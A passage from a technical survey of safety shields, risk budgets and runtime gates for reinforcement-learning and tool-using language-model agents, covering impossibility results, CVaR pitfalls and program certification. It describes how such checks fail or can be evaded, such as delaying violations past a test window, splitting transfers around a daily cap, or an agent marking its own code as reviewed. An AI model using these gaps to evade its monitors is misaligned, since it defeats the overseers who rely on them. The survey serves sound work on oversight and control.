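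The safety guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are never off by more than Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where *x*₀ is the starting budget and γ is the factor by which a cost counts for less with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound and an error of 0.05 doubles it. Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so an operator can't measure it without knowing the true costs. It is likely to be large early in training, when the critic has seen little, so a claim of safety during training needs evidence that the critic is already good.

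In a small example from the paper, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. ProSh allows this policy, but a check that applied the limit to every run would forbid it, because one possible run has a cost above 0.5. Whether allowing it is an advantage depends on whether the operator cares about the average cost or the cost of each run.

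The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three training runs per task. In two tasks the robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, and ProSh stayed below its cost limit of 10 throughout. In two others the robot had to circle inside a boundary, and ProSh met the same limit after a short initial period. ProSh did less well in the last two tasks, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its average cost was below the limit of 5, but the spread between training runs extended above it. Only PPO-Saute, which keeps a budget for each individual run, stayed safe in these two tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

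### Dividing a limit among the parts of a plan

Engineers planning the route of an aircraft or spacecraft often choose the whole sequence of movements in advance. They impose a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability that the vehicle breaks any of its rules. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small passenger aircraft that must fly from Provincetown to Bedford, spend five to ten minutes over a scenic area, and keep the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below 0.001%.

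Computing the probability of any violation is hard, so planners split the limit into parts. This is *risk allocation*. If ξ is the limit on the whole plan and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the limits on its individual constraints, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states the requirement as

$$\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\dots+\gamma_N\ \le\ \xi$$

By the union bound (also called Boole's inequality), a plan that meets every individual limit also meets the overall one.

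An even split wastes much of the limit. Suppose a drone's position has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 10 m, the plan has 100 steps, and the limit on total collision risk is 1%. An even split gives each step 0.01%, which requires the drone to stay 37 m from a building. If the drone passes a building at only one step, the planner can give that step 0.9% and split the remaining 0.1% among the other 99. The drone can then pass the building at 24 m. At the other steps it has to stay about 43 m from any obstacle, which is easy over open fields.

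*Iterative risk allocation* finds such a split automatically. The planner starts with some split, computes the best route, and looks for constraints whose actual risk is far below their share. It moves the unused risk to constraints that are limiting the route and plans again. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a variant that moves the unused risk to constraints the current plan violates, to reach an acceptable plan in fewer rounds.

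Ono and colleagues optimise the route and the split of the risk budget together. This problem is convex when there are no obstacles and the timetable is fixed, so computers can solve it reliably. Obstacles make it harder because the route can pass on either side of each one. The planner therefore searches through the combinations of sides and discards those that can't improve on the best route found so far.

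Even the best split of the risk budget is conservative, because the union bound counts a run once for every constraint it violates. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) makes this point about power grids, where one disturbance may overload several lines at once. It estimates how often violations coincide and relaxes the individual limits accordingly.

Risk allocation limits the risk of a single plan, so a vehicle that replans every few seconds also needs to carry its remaining risk budget from one plan to the next. If each new plan gets the full 1%, the planner repeats the mistake of a check that counts only future risk. To keep the whole flight within 1%, a drone that has used 0.9% to pass the building should plan the rest of the flight with about 0.1%.

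### Limits on the worst outcomes

An operator who worries about rare disasters may want to limit how bad the worst outcomes are on average. When each run earns a payoff, the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible payoff. Banking regulators use CVaR as a standard measure of risk.

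In 2015, Chow and three other researchers proposed a way to optimise CVaR step by step by carrying the level α from state to state. Suppose a third of all runs pass through a dangerous junction, and the worst 10% of all runs are among them. Those runs make up the worst 30% of runs through the junction, so the level becomes 30% at the junction and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over all runs, the level is still 10%, which makes it look like a risk budget. Many later papers adopted the method.

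Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that carrying a risk budget from one action to the next can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, the agent has an even chance of receiving 10 or facing a choice. If it faces the choice, it can accept 0 or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. The agent aims for the highest average over the worst half of runs.

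If the agent accepts 0, the worst half is all the runs with a choice, and its average is 0. If the agent gambles, the worst half is the 20% of runs that lose 50 plus another 30% that receive 10, and its average is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the step-by-step method gives 4.

The method tries every way of dividing the worst half between the two branches, and for each division it uses whichever action is better. If the worst half lies entirely in the branch with the choice, gambling looks better, because its average there is 40. If at most 60% of it lies there, accepting 0 looks better. The least favourable division puts 60% there, which gives an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. But the agent can't choose its action to fit the division, because the division depends on the action. If it accepts 0, the whole worst half falls in the branch with the choice. Computing the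 levels on a finer grid doesn't remove this error.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to inconsistent levels. In an example with three actions, the method chooses the second action because it assigns a level of 0.5 to the state where the choice arises. But once the agent takes that action, the runs that pass through this state are the worst half of all runs, so the correct level is 1. At that level, the method would have chosen the first action. They prove that the method's value for such a policy is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

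They also prove that no single policy based on the state and the carried level can be best for every starting level. In the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 at the choice, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution the operator needs.

The step-by-step calculation is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the level. It fails when used to choose the policy. Hau and colleagues list published methods that relied on it, including one for planning the movements of automated vehicles. The same error would affect a tail-risk budget for a language-model agent if its designer used this decomposition. Hau and colleagues also found that a published decomposition of a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, was wrong even for a fixed policy.

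A decomposition does work for plain *value-at-risk*, the payoff that a run falls short of with probability at most α. This limits the probability of a bad outcome, so the agent can choose how to divide α among the next states, just as it divides a risk budget. With CVaR, the worst case determines the division, so the agent cannot choose it.

There is also a correct way to optimise CVaR, which is to add the payoff so far to the state. It uses the formula

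$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\ =\ \max_z\left(z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{shortfall below } z]\right)$$

For a fixed target *z*, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall, which is an ordinary expected cost once the state includes the running total. The programmer then tries different targets. In the counterexample, the best target for both actions is 10, and it gives the correct value for each. Accepting 0 has an expected shortfall of 5, so its value is 10 − 5/0.5 = 0. Gambling has an expected shortfall of 12, so its value is 10 − 12/0.5 = −14. This method is slower than carrying a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, because the running total can take any value and the programmer has to repeat the calculation for each α.

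## Why a risk limit cannot be enforced without blocking some safe plans

A risk budget works because the agent states, before each action, how much risk it may take in every state that could come next. Most agents only propose actions, without stating these risks. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield for such an agent can guarantee both that every plan stays within the limit and that plans already within the limit go through unchanged.

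### The proof

In the counterexample, the agent has no choice at the start and moves to a left state or a right state with equal probability. In both states it can take a harmless action, which ends the run safely, or a harmful one, which is certain to cause harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action only on the left, or only on the right, has a risk of 0.5 and is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides is certain to cause harm.

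The shield receives the history of the current run and the agent's proposed action, but not what the agent would have done if the random outcome had led to the other state.

Suppose that some shield gives both guarantees, and consider the reckless policy that takes the harmful action on both sides. There are two cases.

- **The shield changes the reckless policy's action on the left.** The policy that is harmful only on the left makes the same proposal there after the same history, so the shield changes that too. But this policy was within the limit.
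- **The shield leaves the action on the left alone.** Harm then occurs with probability 0.5 on the left, so the shield has to change the action on the right to stay within the limit. The policy that is harmful only on the right makes the same proposal there after the same history, so the shield changes it as well. This policy was also within the limit.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. Randomness would not help either. A shield that randomly blocked half of all harmful actions on both sides would hold the reckless policy's risk to 0.5, but it would also interfere with two policies that needed no correction.

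The same argument works for other limits after a small change to the model. For a limit of 10%, the agent reaches the fork in only one run in five and otherwise finishes safely. One harmful action then gives a risk of 10%, and two give 20%. For a limit of 90%, four runs in five end in harm before the fork.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore rely on an assumption about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues construct one shield that uses the best case for those branches and another that uses the worst case.

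The *optimistic shield* treats the agent as innocent until proven guilty. It assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other branch, and it keeps a running total called the *incurred risk*. Let σ(*s*, *d*) be the best-case risk of choice *d* in state *s*, β(*s*) the lowest achievable risk from that state, and *h*ₖ the history up to step *k*. The shield accepts a choice as long as

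$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(\sigma(s_k,d_k)-\beta(s_k)\bigr)\ \le\ \lambda-\beta(s_0)$$

Each term is the extra risk of one choice compared with the safest one, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The right-hand side is the part of the limit that the safest policy leaves unused. If a choice would raise the total above that amount, the shield allows only the safest actions.

In the earlier example with two optional risks of 0.1, a final unavoidable one and a limit of 0.2, the unused part of the limit is 0.1. Taking the first optional risk adds 0.09. Taking the second as well would add 0.9 × 0.09, for a total of 0.171, which exceeds the unused 0.1. The shield therefore blocks the second risk if the agent took the first and allows it otherwise, which no fixed threshold could do. This works because the only runs that leave this path have already ended in harm, so the shield's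 calculation doesn't depend on unknown choices elsewhere.

It stops working if the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk and then always takes the second. The incurred risk stays below 0.1 on each of the coin's two branches, but the total risk is about 23%.

At the fork, the optimistic shield allows a harmful action on the left because it adds 0.5 × 1 to the risk, which is just within the limit. It allows one on the right for the same reason. The shield therefore allows the reckless policy, which takes the harmful action whichever side it reaches, so harm is certain. With ten equally likely states and a limit of 10%, the shield would allow a harmful action in all ten.

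It leaves every safe policy unchanged, because a policy's extra risk is the sum of the extra risks on all its branches, so the share from one branch can't exceed the total. It also gives a weak safety guarantee, which is that some safe policy could have made the choices it allows in any single run, so an auditor with the log of one run could not show that the agent's plan broke the limit.

The *pessimistic shield* starts from the risk of the most dangerous possible policy and subtracts the amount by which the agent's choices have reduced it, again weighted by the probability of getting that far. It allows only the safest actions until this brings the risk down to the limit. From then on it allows every action on that path, because even the worst behaviour afterwards and on all other branches would stay within the limit.

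At the fork, the highest possible risk is 1 and has to fall by 0.5. A harmful action doesn't reduce it, so the pessimistic shield blocks that action on both sides, and the agent can't take any risk. In the three-state example, the highest possible risk is 0.271 and has to fall by 0.071. A harmless first action reduces it by 0.081, so the agent may then take the second risk, but it may never take the first. The worst-case check that Jansen and colleagues mention gives the same result in this example. Unlike that check, the shield can't leave the agent stuck, because it always allows the safest actions.

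This shield makes every policy safe, but it may block a safe policy whenever some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. At the fork, a shield could safely allow the harmful action on the left if it always blocked that action on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe, and they prove that every Markov decision process has such a shield.

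There are usually many such shields. At the fork, the designer can choose any number *p* between 0 and 1 and let the agent take the harmful action with probability up to *p* on the left and up to 1 − *p* on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5. None of these shields allows everything that another allows, so the designer has to decide how to divide the risk between the branches, much as Chow and colleagues had to decide in advance how much cost to set aside for each state.

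The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield would allow it. Each of these permissions is safe as part of some consistent division of the risk, but the optimistic shield fails because it combines permissions from different divisions.

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) gives another way to choose among safe shields. It assigns a penalty to each blocked action and looks for a set of allowed actions that guarantees the required property at a low total penalty. It also proves that choosing the allowed actions at random can be less restrictive than using a fixed rule. At the fork with a limit of 0.4, for example, a fixed rule has to block both harmful actions, but a random rule can allow the left one in 80% of runs, which gives a risk of exactly 0.4. Finding the best set of permissions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on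 all large models.

### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Heck and colleagues avoid this search by using records of what the agent tries to do. Their *offline* construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a list of recorded situations and choices. For each one, it adds the choice and the earlier choices that led to it, then computes the risk of the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow. It keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit.

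The shield's decisions depend on the order of the list. If the harmful action on the left comes first, the shield accepts it and later refuses the one on the right. A useless risk near the top can leave too little of the risk limit for a valuable one further down, so the designer may want to filter the records first. The finished shield agrees with some saturated shield on every choice in the list.

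The *online* construction needs no records in advance. The shield stays fixed during each run, or *episode*. After the episode, the construction uses the choices the agent proposed to expand what the shield allows in the next one. The agent therefore has to propose a risky choice and be refused at least once before the shield can allow it.

Allowing a new choice before the episode ends can be unsafe, even if the enlarged shield would be safe. In the fork, suppose the reckless agent arrives on the left and proposes the harmful action. Adding this one permission gives a safe shield with a worst-case risk of 0.5, so a shield that updates at every step allows the action. If chance had taken the agent to the right, the same procedure would have added the permission there instead. Harm is therefore certain, even though every shield the procedure uses is safe.

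A shield's safety depends on all branches together, so it is guaranteed only if the same shield would have applied on every branch. Updating the shield mid-episode violates this condition because the choice of shield then depends on which branch occurred. If the shield is instead updated between episodes, the agent might reach the left branch in the first episode and be refused the harmful action. In the second episode, the shield allows that action on the left and forbids it on the right, but this is fixed before chance determines which branch the agent reaches.

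The limit then applies to each episode separately, so the risk still adds up over many flights.

### The experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated models: a slippery corridor with a pit, the battery-powered device described earlier, and two drone deliveries, the larger with about 87,000 states. They paired each model with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They tested each pair at three risk limits, for a total of 36 cases. They built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent it would supervise.

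The table shows five of these cases. In each cell, the first figure is the probability of harm with the shield and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drone model, greedy | 20% | 91% | 59%, 97% | 0%, 16% | 20%, 74% | 20%, 73% |
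| Large drone model, greedy | 5% | 91% | 5%, 26% | 0%, 16% | 5%, 26% | 5%, 25% |
| Large drone model, random | 5% | About 100% | 78%, about 100% | 0%, 76% | 5%, 77% | 4%, 76% |
| Battery device, greedy | 5% | 48% | 16%, about 100% | 0%, 77% | 5%, 85% | 5%, 84% |
| Corridor, greedy | 20% | 13% | 13%, about 100% | 0%, 2% | 13%, 97% | 13%, 94% |

The corridor agent in the last row was already within its limit, so an ideal shield would have blocked none of its choices, but the pessimistic shield blocked 98% of them. In theory, the pessimistic shield can allow more than the classical shield, which tolerates no risk, but apart from sampling error it did not do so in any of the 36 cases.

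The optimistic shield hardly helped random agents. In the corridor, under a limit of 5%, a random agent came to harm in 73% of runs both with the optimistic shield and with no shield. This is probably because a random agent spreads its runs over a huge number of paths, each with a tiny probability, so the incurred risk on any one path barely grows.

The offline and online shields are proven to stay within the risk limit, and they often allowed much more than the classical shield, but they did not always use the limit well. For the greedy agent in the large drone model with a limit of 20%, the offline shield allowed 74% of choices and used the whole 20%. A shield that allows any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's risk allowed 92% of choices at a risk of 14%. The fixed-margin shield is not guaranteed to stay within the limit, but this result shows how much can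 depend on which risks a shield accepts first.

Heck and colleagues also built a *memoryless* version, which considers only the current state and the proposed choice. In the large drone model with the greedy agent and the 20% limit, it allowed only 16% of choices, no more than the classical shield. With the battery device, it allowed 92%, slightly more than the 91% of the offline shield with full memory. A memoryless shield can allow a choice only if that choice is safe after every history that leads to the current state, which is a harder condition to meet. But once it allows the choice, it does so for all those histories, including ones that never appeared in the records.

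The shields were fast enough for many uses. On one processor core, including simulation time, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. None needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. Long episodes were the main thing that slowed the online shield. In the smaller drone model, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

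All four models contained a policy with no risk, so the experiments don't show how the shields compare when some risk is unavoidable. The shields also need the full model and the agent's probability of choosing each action, and those probabilities may not be available if the agent is another company's product.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem doesn't apply to a limit of zero, where the classical shield gives both guarantees. It also doesn't apply if the agent declares its budgets in advance, as in the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. At the fork, the agent would have to declare its budgets for both sides before one is picked at random. Declaring 1 for the left and 0 for the right would let it take the harmful action on the left only. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method, with its guarantees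 on safety and reward, to models whose probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. These guarantees don't contradict Heck and colleagues, because the declaration contains the information that their shields lack. The shield can still block a safe policy's actions if the declaration is wrong.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example of this difficulty that Haviv published in 1996, before shields existed. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. Half of all runs enter a branch where the system will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. In the other half, it can earn $20 per step with 10% of its time in bad states, or $10 per step with less. Earning $20 would bring the average across all runs to 15%, so the system has to choose $10. Yet when it makes this choice, it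 has already avoided the worse branch, and the 10% that comes with earning $20 is below the limit.

The dependence can also make an agent more reckless. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through either of two cave tunnels and must keep its expected wheel damage at or below 5. One tunnel offers a higher reward but may be rocky, and the other is certainly clear. If the rover's imperfect sensor indicates rocks, the expected damage in the higher-reward tunnel is 8, and if not, it is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking this tunnel has an expected damage of exactly 5. The best plan under the limit therefore sends the rover into this tunnel even when the sensor indicates rocks, although the other tunnel is clear. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

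Their remedy is to require that, at every point in the run, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come be at most 5. Under this limit, the rover has to take the clear tunnel after a reading of rocks. Each history now passes or fails by itself, so a check can enforce the rule without information about other branches, and the two-case proof no longer works.

The stricter rule forbids the harmful action in both branches, so it also excludes the two policies that met the original limit. Whether that is a loss depends on which risk the operator is responsible for. A company whose licence caps the crash rate of a thousand drones can offset risk in one branch with caution in the other, because both branches will occur somewhere in the fleet. But a passenger in the left state gets no benefit from what the agent would have done in the right state.

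## Harm that lies in the order of actions, and rules no action check can enforce

Some harms follow with certainty from a combination of actions, each of which would have been harmless without the others. If the state doesn't record the earlier actions, a check on single actions either misses these harms or blocks safe plans.

### One action, two histories

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that has to find out why a software release failed. It may select a version of the program, record a review of that version, and route live traffic to it. Unreviewed code must never receive live traffic. Consider two plans:

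- Select an unreviewed version, record a review, route traffic.
- Select an unreviewed version, route traffic.

Both plans end with routing, which is right only in the longer plan, where the code is reviewed first. A check that compares each action with a fixed list of permitted actions must treat routing the same way in both plans. If the list includes routing, unreviewed code goes live in the shorter plan. If it doesn't, the check also blocks the plan that includes a review.

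Zhu and Wang use two actions, *a* and *b*, to prove that a check without memory can't enforce some rules. In their example, the agent may take either action alone, but not *a* followed by *b*. When the agent proposes *b*, the check receives the same input whether or not *a* has happened. It must therefore either allow *b* after *a*, which is forbidden, or refuse *b* on its own, which is permitted. A better list of actions doesn't solve this, nor does a more intelligent classifier that judges each action in isolation.

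Labeling routing as the dangerous action would not help either. If traffic already goes to whichever version is selected, selecting an unreviewed version breaks the rule.

### What the state has to remember

Adding the missing history to the state fixes this. The release example needs only one extra bit, which records whether the selected version has been reviewed. Selecting another version must reset the bit, or the agent could have one version reviewed and send traffic to a different one.

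Two histories can share a state if and only if the same continuations are allowed after both. For example, the state can omit how many times the assistant read the error log, because that number doesn't affect what the assistant may do next.

Ray's daily cap on transfers needs a number instead of a bit. Suppose the cap is 5,000 per recipient, and a check without memory refuses only single transfers above 1,000. Ten transfers of 900 all pass, and the recipient gets 9,000. Now add a counter for the day's total and allow a transfer of *v* only if

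$$\text{total so far}+v\ \le\ 5{,}000$$

Five transfers bring the total to 4,500. The sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the check blocks it, though it would still allow a transfer of 500. The local check is now exact. No sequence of approved transfers exceeds the cap, and the check blocks only transfers that would take the total over it.

Ray uses one counter for each recipient and day, with a trusted clock to supply the date. This enforces the rule as written, which may not be what the operator meant. An agent can send 5,000 just before midnight and another 5,000 just after. To cap every 24-hour period, the check would have to store the time and amount of each recent transfer, because each one drops out of the total at a different time.

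The counter also has to match what happened. If it included refused transfers, an attacker could use up the whole cap by getting the agent to propose a transfer of 6,000. Ray's gate therefore counts only transfers that went through. Helpers working in parallel can also exceed the cap. If two helpers both read a total of 4,000 and each gets approval for 900, the total ends at 5,800. Zhu and Wang tie each approval to the record as it stood at the time, so when one transfer goes through, the other approval becomes invalid and the helper has to ask again.

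*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules about history depend on records that an attacker may be able to write into. If the assistant can mark its own code as reviewed, the extra bit that records the review is worthless. Zhu and Wang count a duty as done only on evidence that the checker can verify independently of the agent.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

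Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider drew three conclusions:

- The monitor has to judge each run by itself.
- It can't accept a bad beginning in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might end there.
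- If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation begins with a bad prefix. Monitors of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties.

Schneider describes such rules with *security automata*, small machines that read the program's actions one at a time. The automaton for "never send a message after reading a file" has two states, "nothing read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves permanently to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send one. Verification lacked this memory when it separately passed a plan that read a secret file and a plan that sent a message. Basin (2012) notes that rules that grant access based on a program's earlier actions belong to the same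 class.

Several of these monitors can run together and enforce all their rules, because a monitor can always stop the program, and stopping never breaks a safety property in this model. The barrier functions for a wall ahead and a truck behind, by contrast, could conflict because the car had to do something.

Ray extends the result to a gate that decides on an agent's actions before they take effect and can't undo them afterwards. The gate has to meet two requirements:

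- Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never form a bad prefix.
- If the agent's proposals comply with the rule, they all go through unchanged.

Ray proves that a gate can do this for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its *good prefixes*, the histories that could still continue into a compliant run. (The rule must also allow at least one run.)

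If the gate can recognise good prefixes, it only has to refuse any action after which the prefix would no longer be good. Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every finite part of that run from the start could still have been continued into a compliant run. If the agent proposes this run action by action, then at each step a compliant agent could have the same history and make the same proposal. The gate therefore has to allow each action, and so it allows the entire forbidden run. Heck and colleagues used the same idea to show that a shield can't treat two agents differently while they behave alike. Ray also shows that letting the gate decide randomly, or replace actions instead of blocking them, doesn't help here.

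Some safety properties fail the condition about recognition. For example, a gate that can store only a fixed number of facts can't enforce a daily cap for each recipient when the number of recipients is unlimited. The gate also needs correct facts, and Ray separately covers the case where a fallible judge supplies them.

The theorem also assumes that the gate can block whatever would complete a violation. "Answer every request within three seconds" is a safety property, but time passing can violate it, and no gate can block that. The same problem arises with the car heading for the wall. The check can't prevent the crash by blocking the last event before it, so it has to block an earlier action that would take the car out of the safe states.

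### Checking the rules themselves

People who write rules for an agent make mistakes. For example, a rule might require a total to be both above 5,000 and below 500, so it can never fire. A tool that finds every such rule would be useful.

Ray proves that no such tool can exist if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. These counters can imitate any computer program, so deciding whether a rule ever fires would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can solve in every case. Enforcing such a rule is still easy, because the gate only has to update the counters and check them.

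A tool can answer the question if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Ray's proof uses two simplifications. If 5,000 is the largest number in the rules, a total's exact value no longer matters once it passes 5,000. Since each recipient has a separate counter, any cap that can be broken can be broken in a run with a single recipient. The number of cases is then finite, though it may be very large.

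This covers spending caps, rate limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access". It doesn't cover rules that compare counters with each other, such as "refunds never exceed payments", because the difference between two rising counters can go up and down, which reintroduces the halting problem.

### Promises without a deadline

Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually confirmed". The gate has to allow a payment, since an agent that pays and then gets confirmation complies with the rule. If the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule, but the gate can't reverse the payment. Like "the drone eventually arrives", the rule has no bad prefix.

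A mechanism that can delay actions does better, because it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both, as an escrow service does. This doesn't work if the other party sends the confirmation only after receiving the money.

Another option is to set a deadline, which turns the promise into a safety property. Schneider's example is a maximum waiting time for a shared resource. A monitor can then detect exactly when a violation occurs, but it still can't make the missing event happen. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports this limit for a gate on a language-model agent that makes bookings. The gate could prevent wrong bookings but not force right ones, so the remaining failures were omissions.

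A designer can also choose a similar rule that a gate can enforce, such as the safety property "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed." This rule doesn't guarantee that any payment will be confirmed, but it limits the loss to one unconfirmed payment at a time.

### Secrets, which compare two runs

Suppose an assistant reads a confidential note about whether a merger will go ahead, then sends a colleague the message "Lunch at two". If it would have sent the same message whatever the note said, the message reveals nothing. But if it would have written "Lunch at one" had the merger been off, the message reveals to anyone who knows the code that the merger is on. The log is identical in both cases, so a check on the logged actions can't distinguish them.

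A secrecy rule requires that what an outsider observes would have been the same if the secret had been different. This isn't a condition on single runs, so Schneider concludes that no monitor of a single run can enforce exactly this rule.

Blocking an action can even cause a leak. Removing some of the possible runs never violates a safety property, but it can violate secrecy, because the remaining runs may reveal something that the full set concealed. If a gate stops the lunch message only when the merger is on, the colleague can infer from the missing message what the note contained.

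In practice, monitors enforce a stricter safety property that implies secrecy, such as "send nothing after reading the note". Under that rule, the assistant can't arrange lunch at all.

Like secrecy, a limit on the probability of harm is a condition on the whole set of possible runs.

### Certifying a program before it runs

One could examine the whole plan in advance instead of watching actions. Agents often write short programs and submit them to run, so a gatekeeper could read each program and decide whether to admit it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that vetting programs is harder than blocking actions, even for the simplest rule.

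The gatekeeper may rely only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules: the program never opens a certain safe, its published output does not depend on the secret, and it eventually answers every request. The table compares what machine-checkable evidence can establish with what a gate can do during the run.

| Rule | Evidence exists for every violation | Evidence exists for every compliant program | A gate can enforce it exactly |
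|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same output whatever the secret | No | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does. No method can confirm, for every program that never opens the safe, that it never will. For any computation, we can write a program that carries it out silently and then opens the safe. This program never opens the safe exactly when the computation never ends. A method that worked for every such program could therefore confirm that any endless computation never ends, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

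The same construction works in both directions for the other two rules. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, and publishes 0 only after a long computation ends if the secret is 1. The program leaks the secret if and only if the computation never ends, and no finite wait can show whether the program is slow or will never publish.

This problem can arise in an ordinary-looking program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper appeared.

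A gate on actions can guarantee a safe run without anyone establishing whether the program is safe. It lets the program search indefinitely and blocks any attempt to open the safe. This works provided that every attempt passes through the gate and stopping the program there does no harm.

#### Longer rulebooks and time limits

Adding more rules to a gatekeeper still leaves some safe programs that it can't certify. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence of its own safety and, if it finds any, opens a locked safe, which is forbidden. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and is in fact safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code, so for every extended gatekeeper there is another such program, about as long as the extended code, that it can't certify.

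A time limit makes the question answerable. If every program stops after *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for *T* steps and see what happens. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that finishes early enough for the program to do this is wrong about that program. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as a trial run.

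#### Why finite models are different

Earlier methods found the safe states of a model exactly, which is consistent with the theorem because those models have finitely many states. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same states forever. Pérez-Acle's programs have unlimited memory and may never repeat a state. For finite models, Pérez-Acle also gets exact answers, including for all 2,744 possible models with three states, of which 1,850 satisfy the safety rule.

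Computing the answers may still be impractical. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps, which is about a billion with 30 bits of memory. This is a worst-case bound, so it is compatible with the short running times of algorithms such as iPI.

#### How often the problem arises

Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Watching for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and watching for 128 steps missed none.

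By contrast, however long the test for the secrecy rule ran, it wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. The rejected programs publish the same endless output for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one output is longer than the other.

The results were reversed for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program that did the opposite of what that gatekeeper predicted, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

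The random sample is weak evidence about real agents because nobody deploys random programs. Pérez-Acle also excluded from the error counts any program whose behaviour the analysis couldn't determine, and late violations may be most common among those programs. An agent that wanted to pass a short test could do so just by delaying any violation until the test ended.

A checker can still be useful without determining whether every program is safe. It needs a set of programs to accept that includes all the required ones and none of the forbidden ones, and it can reject the rest. The Linux kernel's checker for small extension programs works this way, accepting only those it can prove safe. Simple criteria can exclude many safe programs, though. A rule that allowed only models with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 72% of the safe models with three states and 47% of those with five.

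### Checking each change of plan

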